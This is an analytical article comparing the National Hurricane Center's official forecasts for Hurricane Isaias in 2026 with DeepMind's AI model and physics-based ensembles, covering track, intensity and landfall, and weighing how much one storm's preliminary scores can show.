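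The forecast would look a little worse if compared only with forecasts made under similar conditions. Official track errors tend to be smaller for stronger storms, and when US watches and warnings are in effect, probably because aircraft collect more data. On Thursday morning, Isaias was already a hurricane, warnings were in effect, and aircraft were flying through it.

Isaias was hard to forecast because it was about to change direction. At 4 am on Thursday it was moving east-north-east at 8 knots. Extending that motion to the time of landfall would have put the storm's centre about 265 nautical miles south of Destin. The official forecast's error was about 77% smaller. The NHC similarly measures its skill as the percentage improvement over a simple baseline, and its average two days ahead is about 71%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the NHC's baseline also uses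 the typical paths of past storms and might have predicted some of the turn north.

Most of the error in the NHC's official forecast was in the location of landfall. Its track had the centre crossing the coast between 9:30 and 10 pm on Friday, only about an hour later than it actually did. The NHC avoided the worst error of the physics-based ensembles, which predicted landfall at least a day too late and would have left people less time to prepare.

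Their position errors were also larger than the official forecast's 61 nautical miles. If those errors were more than double the five-year average at this lead time, they exceeded 108 nautical miles (124 miles).

The official error in the landfall point then stayed about the same for much of Thursday, although the average official error falls from 54 to about 41 nautical miles when landfall is 12 hours closer. By that evening, Yonge and Duggins reported, the forecast landfall was at the Alabama–Florida border. That was just over 50 nautical miles west of the actual point, not counting any error in timing. The error may have persisted because the NHC moves its track gradually, but the models it favoured may also have been too far west.

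The Isaias forecast also erred in an unusual direction, placing the storm too far south-west. In 2025, official Atlantic forecasts tended to place storms too far north-east, by an average of 23 nautical miles at two days, so correcting for that bias would have increased the error for Isaias.

GDMI's error for the same time does not seem to have been made public, so it is unclear how much accuracy the NHC lost by not following the model completely. If the official track was still west of GDMI's on Thursday morning, as EconoTimes reported it was on Wednesday, GDMI's was probably closer to Destin. In 2025, GDMI's two-day Atlantic forecasts were off by an average of 41 nautical miles, compared with 49 for the official forecasts of the same storms. A similar improvement for Isaias would still have put the predicted landfall well west of Destin.

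### The forecast of its strength

Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, told Meszaros that DeepMind's model led on Isaias's track but did not match the NHC's blended forecast on intensity. He gave no numbers, and none seem to have appeared since. By "blended forecast" he most likely meant the official forecast, although he could have meant an automatic blend such as HCCA. He did not say that physics-based models in general had beaten DeepMind on intensity.

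The official forecast also underestimated Isaias's peak winds. On Thursday morning it predicted sustained winds of 110 mph at 1 am on Friday and 105 mph at 1 pm. A straight line between the two gives about 106 mph at 7:20 am, when Isaias actually had winds of 120 mph. The forecast was therefore about 14 mph too low, compared with an average official error of about 9 mph at that lead time.

Forecasters predicted that Hurricane Isaias would peak at Category 2, but it reached Category 3. Its highest recorded wind speed was 120 mph, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

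The forecast of wind speed at landfall was much better, partly because two errors cancelled. The NHC expected 105 mph winds over the Gulf on Friday afternoon and some further weakening before the coast. Isaias became stronger than that, then weakened more than expected, and made landfall with 105 mph winds. Interpolating between the official figures for 1 pm and 1 am, as for the track, would give only 78 mph at landfall. That would be misleading because the 1 am figure is for a storm already inland, and most of the predicted drop would have come after landfall.

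Brennan's comparison found the official intensity forecasts more accurate than DeepMind's, but DeepMind's large ensemble had already put the chance of a major hurricane above 50% on Tuesday. By Thursday morning the official intensity forecast was close to GDMI's, so the two would have had similar errors. The official advantage presumably came from other advisories.

The 2025 results suggest that the NHC's advantage is at short lead times. In the Atlantic that year, the average official intensity error was 6.1 knots at 12 hours, against 7.1 for GDMI, but at 48 hours GDMI was better, at 12.3 knots against 13.1. Aircraft readings may help forecasters most at short range, because the latest flight can show that a storm is stronger than it appears in a 28 km model. A storm that lasts only three and a half days produces far more short-range forecasts than long-range ones, which would favour the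 NHC in an overall average. This explanation is plausible, but only scores for each lead time can confirm it.

### Did DeepMind call it "right out of the gate"?

The AI forecasts did not settle on a strong storm until the weekend before it formed. Meszaros wrote that DeepMind's model "called it right out of the gate", with the hurricane heading for the western Florida Panhandle, but this overstates how well the first runs did. An assessment that starts from that weekend leaves out the earlier runs, which did worst.

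The claim is much closer to the truth from Tuesday onwards. HurriLab found that more than three days before landfall, DeepMind had predicted its time to within a few hours. Isaias made landfall at 8:30 pm on Friday, so those forecasts came from runs on Tuesday or earlier. The NHC issued its first advisory only on Tuesday afternoon. It is impressive to forecast the landfall time of such a weak and poorly organised storm so well, especially when the physics-based ensembles were a day out.

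Google's forecasts of the landfall location were good but not exact. Isaias came ashore near Destin, at the eastern end of both the AI models' range two days ahead (Mobile to Destin) and Google's range on Friday morning (Gulf Shores to Destin). The middle of Google's Friday range, half a day before landfall, was near Pensacola, about 40 miles from Destin. "Closest to Destin" in HurriLab's analysis therefore means closer than the other ensembles, not exactly right.

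From about three days before landfall, DeepMind's model correctly predicted a fast, strong hurricane that would land well east of Louisiana. That was the most important part of the forecast for emergency managers. On the last morning, it was still uncertain whether the centre would cross the coast at Pensacola or Destin.

In September, Lowry had criticised DeepMind's model because its forecasts of Hurricane Lowell jumped around from one run to the next. Its low errors at every lead time suggest that it was steadier for Isaias, since forecasts close to the storm's actual position must also be close to each other. But these errors are averages over several runs, so one run could still have been far off.

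### How much one storm can show

The NHC scores a forecast only if the storm was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time it was for. Isaias was a tropical cyclone for about three and a half days, from the first advisory to Friday evening. That leaves about 12 forecasts to score at 12 hours ahead, six at 48 hours and two at 72 hours. There are none at four or five days, where DeepMind's lead over the official forecast had been largest earlier in 2026. The whole 2025 Atlantic season supplied 148 official forecasts at 48 hours.

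Even those few forecasts are not independent, because every run had to predict the same turn between the same ridge and trough. A model that made the storm too weak and slow on Tuesday was likely to repeat the mistake on Wednesday, and each repeat counts as another bad forecast in the average. HurriLab's wide margin is good evidence that the physics-based ensembles handled this situation badly, but much weaker evidence of how often they will do so again.

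The same forecasters' errors also vary a lot from storm to storm. In 2025, official track errors were low for Erin, Humberto and Melissa but much larger for Imelda and Fernand. The National Hurricane Center (2026) considers one year too short to establish its normal accuracy, so it uses five. It notes that errors can be larger in El Niño years, because more storms move through the changeable westerly winds farther north. Isaias formed in an El Niño year, and a trough in those westerlies steered it.

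For these reasons the results from Isaias would prove little on their own, but they agree with nearly two seasons of earlier scores. They also fill a gap, because the earlier scores included few storms in the Gulf. Isaias was the only hurricane in 2026 that turned north across the Gulf towards a crowded coast, which made it a better test of what the NHC most needs from the model than another storm over the open Pacific.

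### Preliminary figures and the final scores

HurriLab's figures are preliminary. The NHC's final record of a storm's path smooths out small wobbles and can differ from the positions forecasters used at the time by 5 to 10 miles or more. A change of that size could reorder DeepMind's versions, which were nearly tied, but it would make little difference to ensembles that missed by more than 100 miles.

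Other choices could matter more, such as whether to leave out ensemble members whose storms are too weak to track and so have no position to score. That choice would affect the physics-based ensembles most, because they predicted a weaker storm. A full account of the method would let others check how much difference it makes.

HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, also has a connection to the result. He was the NHC's science officer and led its adoption of AI models before starting the company in June 2026. In *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, a National Weather Service interview from his time at the NHC, he described 2025 as a season of experimentation that included thorough checks of the new models with outside partners. He told Lowry that forecasting now seems to be making "a big jump in skill compared to the past few decades". His experience makes him well qualified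 to judge the models, but he has also argued for using them. Others can compare the forecast tracks with the storm's positions, so his involvement is a reason to repeat the analysis rather than dismiss it.

James Franklin, the retired NHC forecasting chief, had compiled the most recent season-wide scores by mid-October. Lowry reports that these scores still had DeepMind's model ahead of the official track forecast across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. They are also preliminary, and the early scores for 2025 turned out slightly too favourable to DeepMind.

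The Atlantic part has probably not changed much since then. Only Josephine followed Isaias, and *A Bittersweet Summary of the Exceptionally Quiet 2026 Hurricane Season* (McNoldy, 2026) put the season's likely end at 22 October. No final scores for 2026 seem to have appeared by early December. The NHC dated its review of the 2025 season 30 March 2026, so a full comparison of GDMI with the official forecast, on the same storms and at each lead time, will probably not be available until spring 2027.
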